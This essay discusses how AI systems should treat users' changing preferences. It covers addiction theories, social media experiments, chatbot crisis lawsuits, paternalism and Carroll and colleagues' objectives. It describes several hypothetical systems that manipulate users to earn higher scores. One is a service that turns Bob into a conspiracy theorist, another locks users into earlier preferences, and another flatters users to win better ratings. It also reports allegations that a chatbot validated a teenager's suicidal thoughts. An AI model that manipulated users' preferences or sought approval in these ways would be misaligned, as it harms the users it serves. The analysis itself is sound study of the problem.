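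Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but they think preventing them from consuming would make them unhappier still. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They expect both groups to act when they find a way to make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If they are right, an AI system that gives addicts what they choose serves them well.

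Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, reject that conclusion. They propose that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that addicts know this and try to manage it. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, explain the model without the mathematics. People choose what they prefer when they are in a "cold" mode, but in a "hot" mode they use the substance whether they prefer to or not. How likely they are to enter the hot mode depends on their history of use, their way of life and the cues they happen to meet.

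For example, a recovering alcoholic might have a 5 per cent chance of entering the hot mode each evening he spends in a bar and a 1 per cent chance each evening he spends at home. His chance of staying sober for 50 evenings is about 8 per cent in the bar and about 61 per cent at home. A good plan for him is therefore mostly about choosing where to spend his evenings.

### Evidence that separates the two theories

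Some of the evidence fits both Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction and Bernheim and Rangel's. Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* studied tax increases that American states had passed but that had not yet taken effect, and found that smokers look ahead. This counts against the view that smokers ignore the future, but Bernheim and Rangel also expect addicts to respond to future prices. Both pairs of researchers also cite the American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam, most of whom stopped after returning home. Becker and Murphy attribute this to the end of wartime stress, while Bernheim and Rangel attribute it to the absence of cues the soldiers associated with the drug.

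Failed attempts to quit are harder to reconcile with the rational theory. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent abstained for more than three months. Becker and Murphy can reply that smokers are trying different methods of quitting and that most attempts will fail. They have more trouble explaining why people relapse after years of abstinence, when the worst of withdrawal is long over.

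A person who always follows his plans gains nothing by removing options, yet Bernheim and Rangel note that addicts admit themselves to locked clinics and take medicines that make alcohol unpleasant. Such precommitment is strong evidence that addicts' planning isn't fully consistent. It doesn't show that cues cause their lapses, because someone with present bias would also want to limit his own options.

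The most direct evidence for the cue-triggered model comes from neuroscience. The brain's dopamine system learns to predict rewards, and addictive drugs appear to act on it directly, so that it predicts far more pleasure than the drug delivers. When researchers stimulated this system in rats, the rats tried harder to get a reward, but their facial expressions showed no more sign of enjoying it. In people, drugs that block dopamine did not change how much pleasure amphetamine and nicotine users reported. If people can want something more without liking it more, their choices can be poor evidence even of what they will enjoy. However, facial expressions are an indirect measure of a rat's enjoyment, and people are much better than rats at overriding an urge.

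*Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) examined how reported happiness in the United States and Canada changed with cigarette taxes. Higher taxes made people who were likely to smoke happier relative to others. A rational addict should be worse off when cigarettes cost more, whereas a smoker with present bias may welcome the extra reason to stop. The result favours present bias over rational addiction, but it doesn't test the cue-triggered model. In that model a tax can make people worse off, because someone in the hot mode buys the substance anyway and has less money left.

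These disputes matter for a system that learns from behaviour. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* explains that the existing evidence on smoking fitted two models equally well, although one implied that taxes harm smokers and the other that taxes help them. More purchase records would not have shown which model was right, so Gruber and Mullainathan needed a measure of happiness that didn't come from purchases.

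### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested what happens when people stop using a product they value. They recruited 1,661 Facebook users who were willing to leave the site for four weeks in exchange for less than $102, and paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so before the 2018 American midterm elections.

People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day on average. They watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their subjective well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

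Afterwards, those who had left used Facebook less than the control group and wanted less money to leave again. They may have missed it less than they had expected, or they may have lost the habit. Either way, the price they first asked for overstated what four weeks of Facebook were worth to them. But they still wanted some money to leave again, and most went back, so the experiment does not show that Facebook was bad for them overall.

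### How much social media use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 to measure self-control problems directly, and summarise it in *Digital addiction* (2026). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 40 per cent wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and about 42 per cent didn't want to change it.

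The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This is evidence of habit, because using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less.

Another group could set daily limits that took effect the next day and that they usually couldn't override immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89 per cent did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which a person who expected to follow his own plans would have no reason to do.

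From these results, the researchers estimated that people without self-control problems would use social media 31 per cent less, a difference of 48 minutes a day. This estimate comes from an economic model, and the limits themselves reduced use by only about half as much. The effect also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

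In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) also found signs that people pay too little attention to how habits form and underestimate their self-control problems. Some people who would benefit from limits may therefore never ask for them.

Using the apps less had modest benefits. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the group that received payments, and the smaller rise in the group with limits could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated the welfare loss from self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year across American users. But other estimates put the yearly benefit of a single platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion, so people can overuse an app and still be better off having it.

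Participants chose to take part, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, so just adding the feature to an app would probably achieve less. The experiment also predates the spread of short-video feeds, which may be harder to stop watching. In March 2026 an American court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, but the verdict does not measure how much of people's use is unwanted.

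### Products that users wish did not exist

People with good self-control can also be worse off because of what others choose. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much the students would pay, or have to be paid, for all participating students at their university to give it up together. Real payments depended on the answers.

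| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user was $55 better off using the app than being left out while others used it, but $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it. Being left out was therefore $79 worse than nobody using it. Each student has a good reason to stay, and by staying makes leaving worse for the others. Bursztyn and colleagues note that such a trap can arise among fully rational people. An assistant that helped each student get what they wanted, taking the others' choices as given, would keep them all on the app.

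The size of the effect is less certain than the prices suggest. Only 57 per cent of people who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have liked the apps less than other users. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. The TikTok figure is well below the 60 per cent who would pay for everyone on campus to leave it. A general dislike of technology can't explain the results, since only 5 per cent of respondents wanted a world without map apps.

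### Wanting to be badly off

A person who knowingly wants a bad life creates a logical problem for the preference-satisfaction theory. Suppose that each satisfied desire adds its strength to a man's welfare, each frustrated desire subtracts it, and his life is bad if the total is below zero. His ordinary desires add up to −5. Because he feels guilty about an accident, he also wants his life to be bad, with a strength of 10. If his life is bad, this desire is satisfied and his total is 5, which means his life is not bad. If his life is not bad, the desire is frustrated and his total is −15, which means his life is bad.

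Suppose a man's ordinary desires add up to −5, and a life is bad if its total is below zero. He also wants his life to be bad, and this desire adds 10 if satisfied and subtracts 10 if frustrated. If his life is bad, the desire is satisfied and his total is −5 + 10 = 5, so his life isn't bad. If his life isn't bad, the desire is frustrated and his total is −5 − 10 = −15, so his life is bad. Both cases lead to a contradiction, but this doesn't happen for everyone who wants to be badly off. If his ordinary desires added up to −20, satisfying this one would bring the total to −10, and he would have the bad life he wanted.

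Ben Bradley argued in 2007 that no defence fully escapes this paradox, and that it also affects some theories based on pleasure, since people can take pleasure in their lives going badly. One could deny that anyone really wants their life to go badly, but people who hate themselves seem to. One could also exclude desires about one's own welfare, but this looks arbitrary, because wanting one's life to go well seems a perfectly good desire.

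Heathwood had already argued in 2005 that other theories of welfare face the same puzzle. If a man wants all his desires to be frustrated, including that one, a contradiction follows whatever welfare consists in. This suggests that the fault may lie in desires that refer to themselves, much as "this sentence is false" causes trouble for any theory of truth. But the comparison leaves open how well off the guilty man is.

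Bradford Skow proposed in 2009 that desires can be satisfied to a degree. Suppose the guilty man's wish is fully satisfied when his total is −20, half satisfied at 0 and not satisfied at all at 20, and that satisfaction changes linearly between these points. The only consistent answer is then that his wish is about 58 per cent satisfied, which adds about 1.7 points and makes his total about −3.3. This solution is elegant if badness comes in degrees, but less convincing if he simply wants his total to be below zero, since that seems to be either true or false.

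Solving the paradox would still leave a practical problem. If the guilty man wants to lose his friends and does, the theory implies that the loss benefits him. Heathwood's general answer is that satisfying a harmful desire usually frustrates other desires, so the person is worse off overall. This works if the man still wants company. But if guilt has removed that desire, the theory implies that he is better off alone, and many people will see that as a reason to reject the theory.

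### Chatbots and people in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these rates correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused the crises, because many people have suicidal thoughts in any year and some will mention them to a chatbot they use every day.

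OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The clinicians who helped OpenAI assess answers in sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so there is no undisputed standard for a good answer. Anthropic, also grading its own model, reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single risky messages but in only 86 per cent of longer test conversations.

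Independent research has produced mixed findings. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but none of the three reliably distinguished between intermediate levels of risk. A Danish team led by Søren Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes described potentially harmful chatbot use, often involving delusions. The true number may be higher because staff don't routinely ask about chatbots, and the notes cannot show whether a chatbot made anyone's condition worse.

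A chatbot can also help. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder four weeks' access to a chatbot called Therabot, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the group with access. The researchers had trained Therabot on conversations written by experts, and staff monitored its messages. The result therefore applies to a supervised chatbot built for treatment, and a general assistant trained partly on its users' approval may have very different effects.

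Several families have sued AI companies. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in November 2025 that the teenager had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, though it had earlier acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that month.

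A mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful relationship. A judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families. The settlement did not establish whether the allegations were true, and no court had by then decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

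What someone asks for in a crisis is a poor guide to their welfare. Suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Someone who asks an assistant to agree that nothing will improve may sincerely want it to agree, but may be glad a week later that it didn't.

### The case against paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else and care more about the result. An outsider who sees a man break his diet can't easily tell whether he gave in to temptation or decided the diet wasn't worth it, and the man is the one who suffers if the outsider guesses wrong.

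Many people knowingly take risks. Climbers know Everest is dangerous, and about one in a hundred who attempt it dies there. They may want a life with such achievements more than a long one. A planner who counted only years of life would stop them and misunderstand what makes their lives good.

Even smokers are not obviously misinformed. In 1990 W. Kip Viscusi reported that smokers, on average, estimated the chance of getting lung cancer from smoking at about 37 per cent, well above the 5 to 10 per cent he gave as the true figure. Critics reply that young smokers underestimate how hard it will be to quit. But anyone who assumes that an unhealthy choice rests on ignorance needs evidence about what the person believes.

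Paternalism by AI companies is worrying because a company may apply one rule to hundreds of millions of people it has never met, whereas a doctor who overrules a patient knows her and can hear her objections. A company may also call a restriction protective when its real purpose is to avoid lawsuits. Mistaken caution also does harm. A drug user who can't get an answer about a dangerous combination may take it anyway, and someone who mentions a dark thought and receives only a hotline number may stop talking about it.

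Another objection to overriding harmful preferences is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, and overruling them can wrong them even if it makes them healthier. On this view, the harm a preference causes is a reason to warn or persuade the person, but not to take the decision away.

The case against overriding informed and settled choices is powerful, and it should protect a climber who understands the risks. It has less force when a person has not really made the choice in question. Correcting a false belief leaves the decision with the person. Locking someone out of something at their own request carries out their own plan, although they should be able to cancel the lock with notice. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that interference is easiest to justify when a choice is not voluntary, and an acute crisis or a compulsion can make a choice involuntary. Children have a weaker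 claim than adults to decide for themselves.

The objection to paternalism also does not support maximising engagement. A feed that learns when users are least able to stop favours their impulses in the moment over the plans they made earlier, and they never agreed to that either. Declining to help is not coercion. A friend who won't lend a gambler money leaves him free to gamble, though a refusal constrains someone more when it comes from an assistant they rely on for nearly everything.

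## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Alice, the imaginary user with health problems who wanted help eating healthily, also asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show that an instruction to satisfy people's preferences is incomplete, because whichever request the assistant follows, it satisfies one of Alice's preferences and frustrates another.

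Alice could make the same request for different reasons, so it would help to know why she changed her mind. If she is hungry after a bad day, present bias may explain the request, and she may return to her first view by morning. If her doctor has told her that her blood tests are now normal, her original reason no longer applies. She may have decided, after some thought, that she would rather enjoy her food than live slightly longer. Or the assistant may have spent months soothing her worries because she gave it better ratings when she was content.

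### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give a system whose user's preferences may change. In the table, a "version" of a person is that person with one set of preferences, beliefs and moods, and "inaction" means the system does nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The total over all steps, with each step scored by the person at that step | The person living through a moment seems the best judge of it | The system can gain by turning people into versions that give higher scores |
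| Final | The total, with every step scored by the person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial | The total, with every step scored by the person at the start | Changing the person's preferences doesn't change the scoring | It can trap people in their old preferences, or push them into lives they come to hate |
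| Natural-shift | The total, scored by the preferences the person would probably have had at each step under inaction | It allows for ordinary growth | It gives no credit for helping people improve on that course, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained | The real-time total, using only behaviour that leaves preferences to develop as they would under inaction | It rules out influence | It also rules out good influence, and often leaves only inaction |
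| Myopic | The score of the next step alone, given by the person now | The system can't plan to exploit later changes | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | The total, scored by one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | It works if the developer chooses well | Someone has to choose, and the system may still move the person away from those preferences |
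| Unanimous | No total; it looks for behaviour that every version rates at least as highly as inaction, and that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another | No version is worse off than if the system did nothing | Often only inaction qualifies |

The privileged objective includes proposals to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, known as extrapolated volition.

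A developer can adopt one of these objectives without noticing, through how it collects feedback. If users rate each reply as it arrives and training maximises the total over a conversation, the objective is close to real-time reward. If they rate the whole conversation at the end, it is close to final reward. Learning a user's preferences once and then optimising for them over many conversations resembles initial reward. Ordinary RLHF looks myopic if each reply counts as one step. But if each word counts as a step, it looks like final reward, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them. These comparisons are loose because real feedback comes from many people in many states of mind.

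### Creating desires in order to satisfy them

Real-time reward can lead a system to do something that every version of the person opposes. In an example from the appendix to Carroll and colleagues' paper, the system changes a person or keeps them changed by influencing them, and the person returns to their original self if it does nothing.

| Version of the person | System does nothing | System influences |
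|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Changed | 25 | 20 |

Both versions of the person score inaction five points higher than influence. But over ten steps, the system earns only 50 points by doing nothing, and 185 by influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the tenth (0 + (8 × 20) + 25). The second total is higher because the changed version gives both options higher scores.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a human case with the same structure. He imagines offering someone an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. The addict wakes every morning with a strong desire for another injection. The desire would become painful if he had to wait, but he always has the drug to hand. Suppose the desire has a strength of 10 and each satisfied desire adds its strength to a person's welfare. The addiction then adds 3,650 points a year,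 yet few people would think Parfit had done the addict a favour.

Parfit's example is a problem for summative theories, which add up the satisfaction of all a person's desires. As Heathwood (2020) explains, Parfit argues that desire theories should instead be global, counting only what people want for their lives as a whole or for large parts of them. Most people would prefer a life without the drug to a life with an endless supply of it, so on this theory the addiction does not benefit them. But a system can change global preferences too. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he may sincerely prefer his whole new way of life to the old one.

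Christoph Fehige, a German philosopher, denies that creating a satisfied preference does any good. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he imagines painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. She now has one more satisfied preference, but she is no better off than if everyone had left her and the tree alone. Fehige holds that we have "obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers", and that what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences.

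A system that followed Fehige's view would gain nothing by teaching a viewer to crave the programmes it has in stock. But the view has a serious drawback, since it implies that a long and happy life with one frustrated wish is worse than no life, because the satisfied wishes don't count in its favour. And if only current preferences matter, a system can still avoid frustration by talking people out of their hopes, as the unemployed man's assistant might. To prevent this, the rule would have to keep counting hopes that people have given up.

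### Holding people to what they wanted first

Scoring every step by a person's initial preferences counts hopes the person later abandons. It also looks like a safeguard against manipulation, and it works for Bob if the developer learns his preferences before he sees any conspiracy content. At that point, Bob gives inaction 10 points a step and the content −100, so the system takes no action.

Suppose instead that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. He scores ten steps of content at 1,000 points and ten steps without it at −1,000. If Bob happens to recover after five steps, he will want the content to stop. The system still uses his initial scores, which value the content at 100 points a step, so it shows him more until he relapses. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month might not end the lock-in, since he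 would probably say each time that he wanted the content.

The outcome for Bob therefore depends on when the developer happened to ask. The paper gives a similar example of a therapy chatbot user called Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he first describes what he wants. A chatbot that optimises for those first answers may keep encouraging these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

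An AI assistant that counts only a person's initial preferences can also push him into a life he hates. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He has never pursued it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he can't stand it and scores each step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him, and would do so even if he were far more miserable, because it counts only his initial preferences. If he initially scored a poet's life at +10 a step, for example, the assistant counts fifty steps as +500, while Derek now scores them at −500.

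Using final preferences gives an odder result, because the best plan is to keep Derek a poet until the last step and then stop encouraging him. Presumably he then longs for the poet's life again, and so approves in retrospect of the years he spent hating it.

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from a passage in which Parfit asks whether past desires still give us reasons. Parfit supposes that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He has since lost the desire, but hasn't come to think poetry any less worthwhile. Parfit thinks most of us would say he now has no reason to write poems.

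Wishes about the distant future are a doubtful guide because the person may no longer hold them when the time comes. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a man called Erik whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a terrifying theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now, but he will probably dread it at ninety, when he has to go on the rides.

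Yet an earlier wish sometimes seems to outweigh a later one. Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. In middle age he asks her to consent. Many readers feel that she should keep her promise to the young man.

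Like the young Russian, Alice told someone to refuse her later requests. But the land matters to the peasants as well as to him, while Alice's diet mainly affects Alice. Her later self will live with the illness or the boredom, so she has a stronger claim than he does to reopen the question.

### Giving every version a veto

The unanimous objective avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. A system may influence someone only if every version of that person rates the result at least as highly as inaction. A technical advantage is that each version compares only its own scores, so nobody has to weigh them against another version's. The rule comes from the game theory idea that nobody should be worse off for taking part in a deal.

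The rule works when the versions disagree about what is best but agree about what is worst. For example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The Taylor who becomes a cook prefers cooking, and the Taylor who becomes a teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage Taylor in either direction, although the rule doesn't determine which.

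Bob's versions have no such common ground. Each step of conspiracy content leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, so he vetoes every plan that includes any, and inaction is the system's only remaining option. Influenced Bob would like the content, but he cannot demand it, because the rule protects people only from being worse off than under inaction.

Giving every version of a person a veto is demanding, because the versions include every set of preferences the system could produce, even those it never will. A more persuasive system could produce more versions, so it faces more vetoes. For example, if an assistant could turn a user into a religious fanatic, the fanatic's objection to a biology lesson would count against teaching biology, even if the assistant would never change the user in that way.

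Under this rule, the assistant would probably not place Alice's order, because the Alice who wanted to get healthy would object, but it would leave her free to order the food herself. That seems tolerable for one meal, but less so for someone who relied on the assistant to buy all her food. In that case, it would also be unclear what would count as inaction.

### Averaging the selves

Philosophers have considered a compromise that counts the preferences of several versions of a person but lets none of them overrule the others. Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), discusses someone deciding whether to marry who knows that he will regret either choice. Suppose that, if he marries, he will rate married life at 6 and single life at 8. If he stays single, he will rate single life at 3 and married life at 5. He can't decide by asking which choice he will be glad of. Bykvist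 instead compares how he would rate each life while living it, which favours marriage by 6 to 3.

Pettigrew builds this into a general rule. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. Leaving uncertainty aside, the value of an option is

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

where each U is the value that one of the selves gives to the outcome, and each α is the weight that self receives. The weights add up to one. They may depend on how many values and memories a self shares with the present one, and on whether one self made sacrifices from which another benefits. A woman who is about to abandon her training as a surgeon might therefore owe something to the younger self who gave up her evenings for it.

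Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She currently values independence too much to enjoy police work, but she expects the job to change her values, and she would then be slightly more content as a police officer than she would be as a conservation officer with her present values. Suppose she now rates conservation at 7 and the police at 4, but would rate the police at 8 after joining. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, the police job is worth 4α + 8(1 − α). Conservation is worth 7, because it would leave her values as they are. She should therefore join the police only if α is below 0.25.

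Pettigrew's rule offers some protection against a system like Bob's. A conspiracy theorist shares few values with the man he used to be, so his approval would get little weight, and the system would gain less the more it changed him. But the rule would also discount the approval of someone who had changed just as much through university or recovery from alcoholism. The protection may also not last, because the present self sets the weights, and once the system has changed Bob, his present self is the conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues make a related objection, that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

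All of these calculations depend on people being able to predict how they will value a new life. L. A. Paul argues that they cannot do this for what she calls transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. She argues that a childless woman cannot know what having her own child will be like, so she cannot put a number on it, and that she also cannot assume her present values will survive. Paul suggests that the woman instead decide based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

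An assistant with data on thousands of new parents could offer the woman an estimate. Paul would object that a person who lets statistics settle such a choice is no longer making it from her own point of view. That is a reason to leave the decision to her, but hardly a reason to withhold information that most parents would have liked to have in advance, such as how little they would sleep.

### When a change of preference is legitimate

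None of these rules depends on how a preference changed. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts by the researcher Nora Ammann, argues that this is what matters. Ammann starts from three premises: human values are malleable, only some changes to them are problematic, and AI systems can increasingly affect how they develop. She concludes that developers must avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. Locking Charlie into his first answers would prevent legitimate change, even though nobody manipulated him.

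A rule based only on scores cannot separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she gives a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she gives a nudge +100 and being left alone −100. These scores, and the effects of the system's actions, are the same as in Bob's case. Anyone who thinks that the trainer should nudge Diana but the video service should leave Bob alone must therefore be relying on something other than the scores and effects. Requiring the trainer to leave Diana alone as well would avoid the problem, but then it could never help anyone who was too tired to want help.

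The most obvious test of legitimacy is whether people approve afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed a similar test for nudges, which they consider acceptable if the people nudged are better off by their own judgment. Influenced Bob passes this test, but so does a recruit who has come to love the cult that isolated him from his family. Pettigrew has therefore suggested a stricter test, that people should approve both before and after. This rightly rules out Bob's change, but it also rules out Diana's and those of many schoolchildren.

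Education is a hard case for any test based on consent. A seven-year-old may not want to learn to read, and can't judge what reading will be worth to her. If schools needed their pupils' approval in advance, they could teach very little. If they needed only approval later, a school that taught blind loyalty to a dictator could easily pass, because its pupils would grow up grateful. How a school teaches is a better guide. A good teacher gives reasons that pupils can check, exposes them to people who disagree, and leaves them better able to reject what they were taught, while the dictator's school works only if its pupils don't hear the other side.

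This test isn't perfect either. Parents teach children to share long before the children can follow an argument for it, and few people consider that illegitimate. Perhaps early influence is acceptable if it leaves the child able to reconsider later, which even a firm upbringing usually does.

Adults who enter therapy can consent, and they usually have a goal. A man with a phobia of flying may hate every session where he has to picture a plane, but he asked for the treatment and can stop, so his objections in the moment don't make the change illegitimate. Cases where therapy changes the goal itself are harder. A woman who came to save her marriage may decide to end it. If she decided this by thinking about her own life, with a therapist who would have been equally willing to help her stay, the change seems to be hers. If the therapist steered her, the change is less clearly hers, and a transcript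 might not show which happened.

Some people want to change before anyone influences them. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he were a little more frivolous. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would change him in this way. This second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have, is a good reason to regard the change as legitimate. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues more generally that people can rationally work towards values they only half understand. For instance, a student might take a classical music course because she hopes to come to love something that still bores her.

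Ammann's tentative answer appeals to self-determination, but she accepts that it doesn't settle every case. For example, a person might sign a contract that binds his future self, knowing that his future self will object. The self who signed determined the outcome, but in a sense so did the later self who is trying to get out of the contract.

### What a preference-based aim still needs

An engineer can always add Bob's state of mind to the description of the world and write a single reward function over both. Carroll and colleagues prove that any of their objectives can be rewritten as an ordinary problem with a fixed reward. But someone still has to decide how many points the system gets for pleasing a Bob it has changed, and any number is mathematically valid.

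A better reply for a defender of preferences is that Bob and Diana look alike only because the description leaves out some of their preferences. When calm, Diana might say she wants the trainer to push her when she is tired. Bob would never have agreed to let a video service turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Including these second-order preferences would separate the two cases while still appealing only to what people want.

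Relying on second-order preferences works as long as the system can't change those too. Influenced Bob may well be grateful for his conversion and want the service to protect him from doubt. To discount his gratitude, the developer has to object to how it came about, for example because the service showed him falsehoods or hid its purpose. The developer is then applying standards of honesty and openness that Bob's preferences can't justify, since he has lost the ones that would support them.

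Because of this difficulty, a person's preferences aren't enough by themselves to tell a system what to do, but a system can still use them. When every version of a person wants the same thing, as Taylor's versions want not to be stuck, a system can act on it without a theory of the self. People also help friends through divorces, conversions and career changes without such a theory, and often do it well. They rely on a sense of which ways of changing a friend's mind are fair.

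In Alice's case, the assistant might ask what has changed before ordering the burger. If she says her doctor has cleared her, the assistant can order it. If she says she has stopped worrying since she began talking to the assistant, its developer should find out what it has been telling her.

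## Whether correcting preferences for error rescues the target

A general reply to the objections so far is that a system should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly, not whatever they say or choose at the moment. Asking Alice why she changed her mind is a small step towards this. A clear-headed person would not rank two bets differently because someone had reworded the question, and would not want flattery from an adviser.

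Most of the evidence against preference satisfaction concerns uncorrected preferences, so correcting preferences for error could rescue the goal. Doing so requires a way to tell a person's errors from their values.

### The person you would be if you knew more

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from his informed ones, which are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he thinks it works best. But B is useless against his illness and A would cure him, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks welfare economics should count the informed preference.

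Harsanyi applies the same test to addiction. If an addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he means it by seeking medical help, his informed preference is to quit, even if he gives in to the next craving. Harsanyi also excludes preferences he considers spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

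The theory allows different things to be good for different people. Most patients in severe pain want strong painkillers, but Freud refused them in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. Harsanyi would count both preferences. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) sees the theory's main attraction as the link it makes between a person's good and their own motivation, since without that link people might have no reason to care about their own good.

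In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for finding informed preferences, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts, and the desires that survive count as rational. For example, a man who grew up poor may hoard money long after he has enough, and his desire for more might fade if he kept picturing what it would and wouldn't bring him.

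Brandt's procedure can give odd results. If a childhood fear of dogs is too deep for facts to change, the procedure counts the wish to avoid all dogs as rational. Allan Gibbard pointed out that vivid information can also destroy harmless desires. Someone who dwelt on what was happening in his friends' intestines might stop wanting to dine with them, but that hardly shows the dinners were bad for him.

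Peter Railton's 1986 version makes the informed self an adviser to the actual self. A fully informed person would not want to read a guidebook, because he would already know what was in it, but the guidebook could still help his uninformed self. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

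### Comparing lives that exclude each other

An adviser who knows some physiology can help Lonnie choose a drink, but it is much harder to say what an adviser would need to know to compare whole lives, such as those of a monk and a father of four. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable.

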